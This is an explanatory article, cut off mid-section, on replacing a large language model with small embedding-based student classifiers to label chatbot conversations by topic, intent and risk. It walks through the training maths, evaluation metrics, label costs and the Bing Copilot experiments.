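# Replacing a large language model classifier with a small embedding classifier to label chat traffic

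## How a small classifier is trained to copy a large one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one or more categories from a fixed list. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to label conversations by topic (cooking, software, health), by intent (what the user wants done) or by risk. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system that also powers the chatbot, can do this from written instructions alone, but running one over every conversation is slow and costly. A common remedy is to have the LLM label only a sample, train a much smaller program on those labels, and use that program to label the remaining conversations. The LLM is the teacher, the small program is the student, and the labels the LLM assigns are teacher labels, which much of the literature calls pseudo-labels.

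How much an operator gains from a student depends on what the labels are for. Usage statistics need only a sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI labelled one. The team drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards, picked one message from each, and removed personal details with an automatic tool. They then passed the message and the ten before it to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their prompts defined the categories, which included whether the message was for paid work and which of 24 topics it covered. Nobody on the team read a message. The sample equalled less than a twentieth of one per cent of the roughly 2.6 billion messages ChatGPT carried each day in June 2025, but it was enough to estimate that 73% of that month's messages had nothing to do with work.

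Finding failures takes more labelling. The same team had GPT-5 look for satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message, and counted 1.7 good exchanges for every bad one when people wanted images or other media, compared with more than seven when they were chatting or role-playing. A product team can use these ratios to decide where to look, but it can only find the bad conversations that are in the sample. Misuse is harder still to catch. If a company wants to catch someone seeking help with a weapon, it has to label the conversation in which that happens. In practice, this means labelling every conversation, preferably while it is still going on, so the price of each label starts to matter.

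### From a list of categories to a label on every conversation

*TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure as applied to Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat-based search engine. The first step is to draft the categories, which a team can do by hand but Wan and colleagues did with GPT-4. An LLM first summarized each conversation in a small sample in perhaps twenty words, focusing on what the labels were for. GPT-4 then drafted a list of categories from the first 200 summaries, revised it against each further batch of 200, and checked the wording and format in a final prompt. This produced 10 intents and 25 subject domains, which the researchers lightly edited for clarity.

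Next, the teacher labels a larger sample. For Bing Copilot, GPT-4 labeled 48,160 conversations from ten weeks of traffic, giving each a primary label and any others that applied. Wan and colleagues trained the students on 60% of the sample and divided the rest equally between tuning and testing.

An operator has good reason to check the teacher's work before paying for that many labels. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) do this by running the teacher on 250 texts that people have already labelled. They then read through the disagreements (roughly 50, in their experience) and reword the prompt where its instructions caused the error. The most common mistake they saw was a false positive triggered by loosely related language. For example, when asked to find speeches about immigration, GPT-4 at first picked out any speech that mentioned a foreign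 country. They advise stopping after one or two rounds because the prompt can overfit to those 250 texts.

The third step turns each conversation into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a pretrained model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator uses the embedding model as it is, without retraining it for the task. These models limit the length of their input. Google's announcement of *Gemini Embedding 2*, a current model, gives a maximum of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. If a chat is longer than that, the operator must cut it, summarise it, or embed it in pieces. Each option loses information, which could matter for risk labels because one bad request forty turns into an otherwise ordinary conversation may leave little trace in the embedding.

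The operator then trains the student on embeddings paired with the teacher's labels, chooses a threshold (the score above which the student assigns a label), and runs the embedding model and the student over all the traffic. After that, the operator uses the teacher only when someone changes the categories or wants to check whether the student is out of date.

### What the student computes

Logistic regression is the simplest student in common use. Write x for the embedding, a list of d numbers. For a yes-or-no label the student stores one weight for each of those numbers, together written w, and one constant b. It then computes

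p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x stands for the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d. The result p lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the probability that the label applies. If the sum in the inner bracket is 0, p is 0.5; at 2 it is 0.88 and at −2 it is 0.12. Training means searching for the w and b that make the total of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible over the sample, with y = 1 where the teacher assigned the label and y = 0 where it did not. A confident wrong answer adds a great deal to this total and a confident right one adds almost nothing. Most implementations also add a penalty on large weights, so that the student does not latch on to accidents of the sample.

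When each conversation gets exactly one of K categories, every category k has its own weights and the probabilities have to share out a total of 1:

p_k = exp(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j)

Wan and colleagues use this version for the primary label. Where several labels can apply, they train a separate yes-or-no student for each category. With an embedding of 1,500 numbers and ten categories, logistic regression has 15,010 numbers to learn, and applying it takes a small fraction of a millisecond. It can only divide embeddings with flat boundaries, so it depends on the embedding model to place the categories on different sides of a plane.

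Gradient-boosted trees can learn a boundary that isn't flat. A decision tree tests one number of the embedding at a time, for instance whether the 212th is above 0.03, and then raises or lowers the score slightly depending on the results. One tree is a poor classifier, so boosting builds hundreds in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after adding up the earlier ones. The score after m trees is F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η·h_m(x), where h_m is the newest tree and η is a small step size. Wan and colleagues chose LightGBM, a fast implementation of this method. Boosted trees work very well on spreadsheets, where each column means something by itself, such as age or income. They suit embeddings less well, because an embedding spreads meaning over many numbers and a tree tests only one at a time.

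The two-layer neural network, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, first computes a few dozen or a few hundred intermediate values h = max(0, W₁x + b₁). Each is a weighted sum of the embedding, with negative results set to zero. The network then applies the logistic formula to h instead of x. Setting negatives to zero lets the boundary bend. Such a network could, for example, mark conversations that concern medicine and also ask for a dose, but not those that do only one of the two. With 100 intermediate values, the ten-category student from above grows to about 151,000 learned numbers, which is still tiny beside an LLM but enough to memorise the quirks of a small training sample.

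The same literature covers two types of classifier closely related to the embedding classifier. One is a small fine-tuned text model, such as BERT, which has roughly 110 million parameters. It takes the text itself as input, and training adjusts the whole model. Pangakis and Wolken's student models are of this type. The other is an activation probe, which uses the internal activations of the chatbot that the operator wants to monitor instead of an embedding model.

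Wan and colleagues and Pangakis and Wolken both describe their work as distillation, and Pangakis and Wolken cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean for the idea. In the stricter sense, distillation means training the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives a conversation a probability of 0.55 for coding, 0.40 for education and 0.05 for everything else. The student is trained to match all three numbers by minimising −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k is the teacher's probability for category k and p_k is the student's. Training on the teacher's labels keeps only the word "coding", which amounts to setting q to 1 for that category and 0 for the others. This discards the information that education was a close second, and it gives a doubtful case the same weight as an obvious one. However, any LLM can supply plain labels, including one rented over the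 internet that returns only text.

The student also outputs a probability, which must be turned into a label. If the categories are mutually exclusive, the one with the highest probability is usually chosen. For a yes-or-no label, the conventional threshold is 0.5, but operators can change it. Raising it removes some wrong labels but misses more correct ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Operators normally choose the threshold on the part of the sample set aside for tuning, because choosing it on the test data would make the result look better than it is.

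### Scoring the student

Take an invented test of 200 conversations. Annotators have sorted them into writing, coding and medical, and the student has done the same.

| Annotators' label | Student: writing | Student: coding | Student: medical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Coding | 8 | 70 | 2 | 80 |
| Medical | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 104 | 80 | 16 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of conversations on which the student matches the annotators: (90 + 70 + 12) / 200 = 0.86.

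Precision and recall are calculated for one category at a time. The student labelled 16 conversations "medical" and was right about 12 of them, so its precision for that category is 12/16 = 0.75. The annotators found 20 medical conversations, including those 12, so its recall is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and it falls towards the lower figure when they are far apart. The false-positive rate is the share of non-medical conversations that the student wrongly labelled "medical", which is 4 out of 180, or 2.2%.

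Macro-F1 and micro-F1 each summarize all the categories in a single figure. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 values, (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.81, so the 20 medical conversations count as much as the 100 about writing. Micro-F1 pools the right and wrong decisions from all categories before computing F1. Here it is 0.86, the same as accuracy. Micro-F1 and accuracy are always equal when every conversation gets exactly one label, because each mistake is then a false positive for one category and a miss for another. They can differ when a conversation can have several labels. A macro-F1 well below the micro-F1 usually means that the student does badly on the rare categories, which tend to be the ones that matter for risk labels.

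Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. In the table, the annotators label 50% of conversations "writing" and the student labels 52% that way, so if both labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on writing in 0.50 × 0.52 = 26% of cases. Coding adds 16% and medical 0.8%, for a total chance agreement of 0.428. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.86 − 0.428) / (1 − 0.428) = 0.76. This is Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators; Fleiss' kappa handles more than two. Wan and colleagues follow a common convention in treating values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and higher values as substantial. Researchers mostly use kappa to check whether people agree on a set of categories. If they don't, a student's accuracy on those categories is hard to interpret.

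All these figures depend on where the "true" labels came from, and the experiments use two sources. Human annotators decide gold labels, usually by majority vote. Wan and colleagues obtained these for 400 English conversations, with three annotators on each and a fourth to break ties. Gold labels are slow to produce, so for a larger test of about 10,000 conversations in many languages, they scored the students against GPT-4's labels. Accuracy on that test measures how often a student agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, even where GPT-4 is wrong.

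The student's agreement with the teacher only loosely constrains its accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of conversations and the student agrees with it on 90%. The student's accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, because one can be right and the other wrong only on the 10% of conversations they label differently. Where it falls depends on the teacher's mistakes. If they are random, a student trained on thousands of examples may average them out and do slightly better than its teacher. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student learns it as part of the category. Pangakis and Wolken warn that training on GPT-4's labels would magnify such biases rather than offset them.

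Gold labels are also fallible, because many of the categories that operators care about concern what a user intended, which, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge, nobody observes directly. They validated their prompts against people's judgements of conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users had agreed to share them. This test measures whether the LLM makes the same guess as a human reader.

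### What the labels cost

The bill for a student has two parts:

(sample size × teacher's price per conversation) + (traffic × price of embedding and student per conversation)

Without a small classifier, an LLM has to label every conversation, so the cost grows in proportion to traffic. In early 2024, this cost far more than training a small classifier. Pangakis and Wolken estimated that using GPT-4 to label 6.2 million tweets for a study of news coverage would cost $8,990, assuming 620,000 prompts of ten tweets each, with about 1,000 input and 150 output tokens per prompt. Having GPT-4 label only 1,000 tweets and fine-tuning a small text model on those labels would cost under $15.

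The cheapest LLMs have since become much cheaper. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI priced both models at half their predecessors' prices or less, and describes them as suited to common tasks that need less intelligence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of the two, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the tokens in Pangakis and Wolken's calculation would cost about $109.

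Embedding prices have not fallen as fast as LLM prices. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists text-embedding-3-small at $0.02 per million tokens and text-embedding-3-large at $0.13, so embedding a text with the larger model now costs more than having Luna read it. Embedding models still have the advantage of needing no instructions, whereas an LLM must read the category definitions along with every conversation.

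For example, suppose each conversation has 1,000 tokens, the instructions add another 1,000, and the answer takes 20. The teacher is GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Labeling 50,000 conversations, about as many as in the Bing Copilot work, would then cost $210. This leaves out the cost of the student's computation, which is negligible.

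| Method | Cost per million conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol on everything | $4,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna on everything | $210 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 25 conversations per prompt | $114 |
| text-embedding-3-large and student | $130, after $210 for the sample |
| text-embedding-3-small and student | $20, after $210 for the sample |

The break-even traffic is the cost of the sample divided by the saving on each conversation. Against Sol, a student on the small embedding pays for itself after about 50,200 conversations, barely more than the sample. Against Luna, it takes 1.1 million conversations, or 2.6 million if the student needs the large embedding. Labeling ten million conversations would cost $42,000 with Sol, $2,100 with Luna and $410 with the student on the small embedding. The last two are both minor expenses for a company of that size, and an engineer's time to build and maintain the student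 could easily cost more than the difference. These figures don't account for quality, and a student that copies Sol well might be more or less accurate than Luna. They also assume that the LLM answers without hidden reasoning, which at 200 tokens per conversation would add $100 to Luna's price per million conversations.

The human gold labels cost the same either way. Pangakis and Wolken estimate that paying a trained assistant to label 1,000 tweets would cost $187, assuming 45 seconds per tweet and $15 an hour. Conversations take longer to read. A decent test set therefore now costs about as much as labelling a million conversations with Luna, which makes it a poor place to save money.

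The third row of the table is based on *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (April 2026), in which Pipal, Vogel and colleagues point out that most researchers send an LLM one text per prompt and pay for the same instructions every time. They ran 3,962 tweets about content moderation through eight current LLMs in batches of 1 to 1,000. Trained assistants had coded the tweets for relevance, topic, stance and the framing of the problem. Moving from single tweets to batches of 100 cut token costs by more than 80%, and six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Much larger batches were riskier. At 1,000 tweets per batch, two small OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost between 27 and 36 points, often because their output no longer had a readable format.

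Pipal and colleagues also tried asking for many labels in one prompt. With ten questions per tweet, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of the single-question result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, most models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. A four-question prompt padded to the same length with background text did as well as a short one, so the loss came from the number of questions rather than the length of the prompt. For comparison, the human coders had disagreed on between 6% and 21% of the tweets, depending on the question.

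Batching weakens the case for a student considerably, though less for chat than for tweets, because it saves only the repeated instructions. If the instructions take I tokens, each text takes t, and b texts share a prompt, batching cuts input tokens by a fraction I(1 − 1/b) / (I + t). For a tweet of 35 tokens under 2,300 tokens of instructions, the length of Pipal and colleagues' four-question prompt, batches of 25 remove about 95% of the input. For the conversations in the example, they remove 48%. That still makes Luna cheaper than the large embedding, so a student built on that embedding never breaks even, and the break-even point for one built on the small embedding rises to 2.2 million conversations. It is unclear whether accuracy would hold, because 25 such conversations make a prompt of some 26,000 tokens, and Pipal and colleagues tested only short English tweets on a single subject.

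An operator who distrusts long prompts can save about as much with caching, in which the provider stores the repeated opening of a prompt and charges less to read it again. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on Luna, which would bring the cost in the example to about $120 per million conversations with one conversation per prompt.

Some operators will still want a student. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume and the list prices in the example, Luna would cost about $550,000 a day with one message per prompt, and the small embedding would cost about $53,000. A filter that has to act during a conversation cannot wait for 24 other messages to fill the prompt. An operator who stores the embeddings can also add a category later by paying for the teacher to label one new sample and training a new student on it, whereas an LLM would have to process the entire archive again.

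## Bing Copilot: one label per conversation

Microsoft's Bing Copilot experiment is a good starting point for evaluating student classifiers because Wan and colleagues ran the students and their teacher on the same chat traffic and labelled some of it by hand. The simpler of their two tests covers only the primary label.

### Ten intents and 25 domains

The traffic came from the ten weeks between 6 August and 14 October 2023. Wan and colleagues randomly sampled about 5,000 conversations from each week, removed personal details with one automatic filter, and used another to discard conversations with harmful or inappropriate content. GPT-4 labelled the remaining 48,160, about half of which were in English. They used about 28,900 for training and about 9,600 each for tuning and testing.

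The ten intents range from finding a website to small talk, and several are similar. Asking for the capital of France is seeking a fact, while asking how AI differs from machine learning is seeking an explanation of a concept. Help choosing a birthday present counts as general advice, and help with a bug counts as technical assistance. The 25 domains are subjects such as law, finance, software, or physics and chemistry.

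GPT-4 had drafted both lists from a separate sample of 9,592 conversations. Wan and colleagues compared its drafts with an older method, which groups embeddings into clusters and has an LLM name each cluster. Three of the researchers judged 200 English conversations without knowing which method had produced each label. For each conversation, they chose the better fit between the assigned label and a random one from the same list. Some of the clusterings produced good domains but poor intents. Wan and colleagues suggest that an embedding readily captures what a conversation is about, but working out what the user wants takes reasoning. If that's right, a student model given only the embedding would probably label intent poorly.

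They tried two embedding models. OpenAI's standard model at the time, text-embedding-ada-002, turns a text into 1,536 numbers. Instructor-XL, an open model, reads a short instruction about the task along with the text. They trained a logistic regression, boosted trees (LightGBM) and a two-layer neural network on each model's embeddings, which made six students for intent and six for domain. They chose each student's settings, such as tree depth, by its accuracy on the tuning set. GPT-4 had labelled that set too, so both training and selection rewarded agreement with GPT-4.

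### Level with GPT-4

The table below shows accuracy and macro-F1 against the human gold labels for the 400 English conversations, and agreement on the larger multilingual test set.

| Classifier | Intent: accuracy | Intent: macro-F1 | Intent: agreement with GPT-4 | Domain: accuracy | Domain: macro-F1 | Domain: agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.655 | 0.640 | – | 0.638 | 0.603 | – |
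| ada-002, logistic regression | 0.658 | 0.639 | 0.746 | 0.640 | 0.573 | 0.705 |
| ada-002, LightGBM | 0.642 | 0.536 | 0.702 | 0.560 | 0.476 | 0.633 |
| ada-002, neural network | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.744 | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.703 |
| Instructor-XL, logistic regression | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.622 | 0.562 | 0.639 |
| Instructor-XL, LightGBM | 0.602 | 0.455 | 0.652 | 0.588 | 0.505 | 0.583 |
| Instructor-XL, neural network | 0.650 | 0.593 | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.569 | 0.639 |

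On intent, logistic regression on ada-002 embeddings matched the human label in 263 of 400 conversations (65.8%), and GPT-4 matched it in 262 (65.5%). The neural network did no better than logistic regression on intent and only slightly better on domain, so a linear classifier seems to have been enough.

The students also learned to label intent. Clustering usually groups texts by topic, because that is where they differ most. Training on labels lets a student give more weight to the parts of the embedding that track purpose, even if those parts contribute little to the overall distance between two texts. The students agreed with GPT-4 more often on intent than on domain, although intent was an easier choice, with ten categories instead of 25.

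### The margin of error on 400 conversations

Wan and colleagues conclude that the students are comparable to GPT-4 and sometimes slightly better. They scored each conversation 1 or 0 for the student and for GPT-4, then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. Three of the twelve students were significantly worse than GPT-4, and none was significantly better. The three were all boosted trees, namely the one on Instructor-XL for intent and both of those for domain. The other nine did not differ significantly from GPT-4, but with so few conversations the test could easily miss a real difference.

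A single accuracy of 0.655 on 400 conversations has a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.655 × 0.345 / 400), or 4.7 percentage points either way. The gap between two classifiers needs its own calculation, because both labelled the same conversations. Let b be the number of conversations that only the student got right, c the number that only GPT-4 got right, and n the size of the test. Then

gap = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

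Conversations that both classifiers got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. On the English part of the larger test set, logistic regression on ada-002 and GPT-4 chose different intents for 23.7% of conversations, which would be about 95 of the 400. If one of the two was right every time they differed, b + c is 95 and the margin is 1.96 × √95 / 400, or 4.8 points. If both were wrong in a third of those cases, the margin is 3.9 points. So although the student scored a quarter of a point higher than GPT-4, it could really be four or five points worse or four or five points better.

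The significance tests fit this estimate. The smallest gap they detected was 5.0 points. Over a million conversations, that gap means 50,000 extra wrong labels. It would hardly change a chart of the most popular topics, but someone using the labels to find every conversation of a certain kind would probably notice.

A larger gold set would narrow the margin of error. At the same rate of disagreement, reducing it to two percentage points takes 0.237 × (1.96 / 0.02)², or about 2,300 conversations. Annotators have to read only the 540 or so on which student and teacher differ, since the rest cannot affect the gap between them. The annotators should not know which classifier produced which label. This method only compares the two classifiers, and measuring either one's accuracy still takes human labels on an ordinary random sample.

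Researchers still use gold sets of a few hundred items. *Asking Grok* (2026) examines what people want when they call on the chatbot Grok in social media threads. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter LLM, assigned each request one of nine intents, and two research assistants labelled 500 of the requests to check its labels. Increasing a gold set from 400 to 500 items would only reduce a margin of error of 4.7 points to 4.2.

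### From agreement to accuracy

Chance affects results on the larger Bing test set much less. On around 5,000 English conversations, the same student's agreement with GPT-4 on intent is 0.763, with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. However, this agreement constrains the student's accuracy only loosely, and a short derivation gives the exact limits.

Let t be the teacher's accuracy, s the student's, and a the share of conversations on which they give the same label. Let u be the share on which only the student is right, and v the share on which only the teacher is right. When the two give the same label, they are right or wrong together, so their accuracies can differ only through u and v:

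s = t + u − v

Every conversation in u or v is one on which the labels differ, so u + v cannot exceed 1 − a. The student does best if it is right every time they differ, and worst if the teacher is. Hence

t − (1 − a) ≤ s ≤ t + (1 − a)

If student and teacher agree as often on the 400 conversations as on the rest of the English traffic, then with t = 0.655 and a = 0.763 the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.418 to 0.892. An operator who knew only these two figures could not tell whether the student was a poor classifier or an excellent one.

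The student's accuracy against the gold labels was 0.658, close to the middle of that range. This is almost exactly GPT-4's accuracy, so u and v must be nearly equal, and neither can be more than about 12%. The student and GPT-4 therefore gave the same wrong label on between 11% and 23% of conversations. The student was wrong on 34% in all, so it shared roughly a third to two-thirds of its errors with GPT-4. Copying GPT-4 more closely would not have corrected those errors. A student that copied GPT-4 perfectly would score 0.655, slightly less than this one did.

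Ranking students by their agreement with GPT-4 can also put them in the wrong order. For domains in English, the boosted trees on ada-002 agreed with GPT-4 slightly more often than those on Instructor-XL (0.656 against 0.646), but matched the human labels less often (0.560 against 0.588). The difference on human labels is within the margin of error, but an operator who measured only agreement with GPT-4 would not have seen it.

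Some of the disagreement may come from the teacher's inconsistency. Microsoft Research's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* (2025) describes a later project that labels Bing chats with LLMs. When the engineers put ten conversations into each prompt, an average of 15–20% of the domain labels changed between runs of the same prompt. Labels are presumably more consistent with one conversation per prompt. Still, when chance decides which of two labels the teacher gives, a student that gives the other one may well be right.

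### Agreement among the annotators

The four researchers who made the gold labels often disagreed, so an accuracy of about 65% is not as poor as it would be if the labels were beyond dispute. The researchers' average pairwise kappa was 0.559 on intent, ranging from 0.42 to 0.67, and 0.624 on domain, ranging from 0.58 to 0.68. GPT-4's kappa with the majority label was 0.572 on intent and 0.695 on domain. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the human majority more than the humans, on average, agreed with each other, which makes it sound like the best annotator of the five.

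The comparison favours GPT-4, because a majority vote is more reliable than a single annotator. Suppose a label has two equally common values and each annotator independently picks the right one 80% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The majority of three annotators is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, so a fourth, equally accurate annotator agrees with it in 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.36 between two annotators and 0.48 between the fourth annotator and the majority.

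The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the kappa GPT-4 would need to match a human annotator. If there are ten equally common intents and each annotator's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a pairwise kappa of 0.559 means each annotator picks the right label about 77% of the time. A fourth annotator with the same accuracy would have a kappa of about 0.7 with the majority label, compared with 0.572 for GPT-4.

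That assumption probably overstates how reliable the majority vote is. If the annotators instead disagreed only about conversations that fit two labels equally well, a majority vote would be no more reliable than one person's label, and the fourth annotator would score only about 0.56. The truth is probably between these two cases, so GPT-4 would be at best about as good as an average annotator at labeling intent, and possibly much worse. A fairer test would leave one annotator out of each vote and compare both that person's label and GPT-4's with the remaining annotators' votes.

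All four annotators had a lot of technical expertise, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge may have given them different standards from the general population. When GPT-4 and the majority of annotators disagreed about intent, it was mostly over whether the user wanted a fact or an explanation, or whether they wanted general advice or technical help. On domain, general digital support was often confused with software and hardware issues, and GPT-4 chose the latter too often by the annotators' standard. Ordinary users might have drawn that line closer to where GPT-4 did, in which case both GPT-4 and the student models that copied it would have scored higher.

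### Rare categories and other languages

All twelve students have a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4, even the five with higher accuracy. On intent, the macro-F1 difference is negligible for logistic regression on ada-002. Boosted trees on the same embedding are 10.4 points below GPT-4 in macro-F1, but only 1.3 points below in accuracy. Because macro-F1 is an average over ten intents, a loss of that size is equivalent to two intents falling from an F1 of about 0.5 to zero, which can leave accuracy almost unchanged if those intents are rare.

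One likely reason is that a student learns from its training sample how common each category is, and favours the common ones when the embedding is ambiguous. This improves accuracy, so choosing the students' settings by accuracy did not correct for it. GPT-4 worked from the category definitions and had no information about how common each category was. An operator who cares about rare categories could choose the settings by macro-F1 instead, or give rare examples more weight in training.

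Macro-F1 is a rough measure on a test this small. The 400 conversations cover 25 domains, an average of 16 per domain, and rare domains have fewer. In a domain with eight conversations, mislabeling one more lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points.

Conversations in other languages caused more trouble, and how much depended on the embedding. These are the shares on which logistic regression agreed with GPT-4:

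| Embedding | Intent: English | Intent: other languages | Domain: English | Domain: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | 0.763 | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.673 |
| Instructor-XL | 0.745 | 0.619 | 0.711 | 0.553 |

In English, the two embeddings differ by about two points. In other languages, Instructor-XL is 11 points behind on intent and 12 on domain. An operator who looked only at the 400 English conversations would have seen intent accuracies of 0.658 and 0.655 and might have picked either embedding.

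The non-English conversations have no human labels, so the drop from English is hard to interpret. GPT-4's labels may have been less consistent in some languages, and inconsistent labels are harder for a student to reproduce. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two embeddings, because both students were given the same conversations and labels. Instructor-XL's extra losses must therefore come from the embedding. It's less clear how accurate even the better student was. If GPT-4 systematically mislabeled what Turkish or Japanese users wanted, a student could agree with it 72.5% of the time and still be wrong much more often than in English.

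Getting human labels in many languages is difficult, and relying on machine translation can make those labels less reliable. For *Asking Grok*, research assistants checked Gemma 3's labels by reading English translations produced by the same model. A mistranslation could lead them to the same wrong label as the model.

### Harmful conversations and later weeks

If Wan and colleagues drew exactly 5,000 conversations a week, their content filter removed nearly 4% of them before any classifier was trained. The filter was meant to keep harmful material away from annotators and later analysis, which is reasonable, but a risk classifier has to find that material. The results apply to topics and intents in traffic that another system had already filtered. They don't show how many dangerous requests a student would catch or how many innocent ones it would flag.

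The test also didn't measure how well the students label later traffic. The split was random across all ten weeks, so the students trained on conversations from the same weeks as the test. In real use, a student labels next month's traffic, which includes new games, news stories and product features. A random split can also put near-copies of a popular prompt on both sides, which makes the student look better than it is. Wan and colleagues could have trained on the first eight weeks and tested on the last two, though that would still have shown only short-term changes. The product lasted only another year, since Microsoft dropped Copilot in Bing in October 2024 in favour of the standalone Microsoft Copilot, according to Microsoft Research's *Semantic Telemetry*.

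### After GPT-4 and ada-002

The teacher model is also no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 that Wan and colleagues name, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. OpenAI plans to shut down newer teacher models too. GPT-5-mini, which Chatterji and colleagues used to label ChatGPT messages, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027.

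An operator who trained a small classifier on GPT-4's labels can keep using it after GPT-4 is retired, and it will apply the same rule from month to month. But if the categories or the traffic change after that, new labels have to come from a different LLM, which may categorize some conversations differently. Microsoft Research found that each new LLM interpreted prompts and assigned labels slightly differently. Its engineers first run a new model on a small sample and compare the share of conversations in each category with a known baseline. If the shares differ, they adjust the prompt and try again, although they accept that the new model is sometimes more accurate. Matching shares don't prove that the individual labels match, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

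The embedding model has lasted longer. OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page still lists it, as an "older embedding model", at $0.10 per million tokens. Its successors, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, date from January 2024, and OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still described them as the company's newest in mid-2026. They improved on ada-002 most in languages other than English. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) gives average scores on a multilingual search benchmark of 31.4 for ada-002, 44.0 for the small model and 54.9 for the large one. On a benchmark of English tasks, the scores were 61.0, 62.3 and 64.6. Search is a different task from classification, so a student might gain less from the newer models, but the Bing students had the most room to improve in languages other than English.

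Other embedding models are newer still. Google reports that Gemini Embedding 2 averages 69.9 on a broad multilingual benchmark, up from 68.3 for its previous model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) presents a much smaller model that does better than its predecessor on multilingual text, partly because of gains in classification, but slightly worse on English. To switch to any of these, the operator can keep the teacher's labels but has to embed the training sample again and train a new student, because the old student's weights refer to positions in the old embedding.

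Microsoft's later studies kept the method for drafting categories but mostly used an LLM for the labelling. In Microsoft Research's analysis of Copilot in Bing, an LLM assigned topics to five million sampled chats from August and September 2024. By mid-2025, the same project was running LLM classifiers on hundreds of millions of sampled conversations a week. Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini had made this easier, because it raised Microsoft Research's limit from 80,000 tokens a minute to two million. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, including instructions, labelling a sample of 48,160 would take about 20 hours at the old limit and 48 minutes at the new one. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot Chat for businesses, combined categories from Wan and colleagues' method with some from product managers, and used GPT-4.1-mini to assign all the intents.

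Microsoft Research's account describes student classifiers as one of several ways to save money. The recipe is close to the one from 2023, but uses text-embedding-3-large as the embedding model. Each conversation needs only one embedding, which all the classifiers share, whether they label topic, satisfaction or the user's expertise. The engineers warn that a student may be less accurate than prompting an LLM and may need graphics processors. They also call the LLM's labels "golden classifications", so a team that followed the recipe could report high accuracy on "golden" labels that no person had checked.

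*Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) still uses the same basic design, a neural network that predicts a conversation's intent from precomputed embeddings. Its two hidden layers have 2,048 and 1,024 values, while Wan and colleagues' networks had a single hidden layer of at most 256. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the network has about 4.2 million weights. To stay within 1,024 tokens, the system cuts the middle out of long turns. It trains on up to the first four turns of each conversation but, once deployed, reads up to the last four. The held-out test conversations come from the same labelled set as the training data, so the test measures how well the network recognises intent from the opening of a conversation. Its accuracy at turn twenty could be quite different.

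## Bing Copilot: several labels per conversation

A conversation about what to eat before a marathon belongs under both food and fitness, but a single primary label records only one. Wan and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 and the annotators give each Bing conversation every intent and domain that applied, and trained a second set of students on GPT-4's answers. Precision and recall were far apart, which can happen when a classifier is free to assign too many labels or too few. Most of the students had a higher F1 than GPT-4.

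### GPT-4 labels more freely than people

On the full set of labels, the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.422 for intent and 0.467 for domain. GPT-4's kappa with the human gold labels was lower, at 0.271 for intent and 0.102 for domain, although GPT-4 had done well on the primary label.

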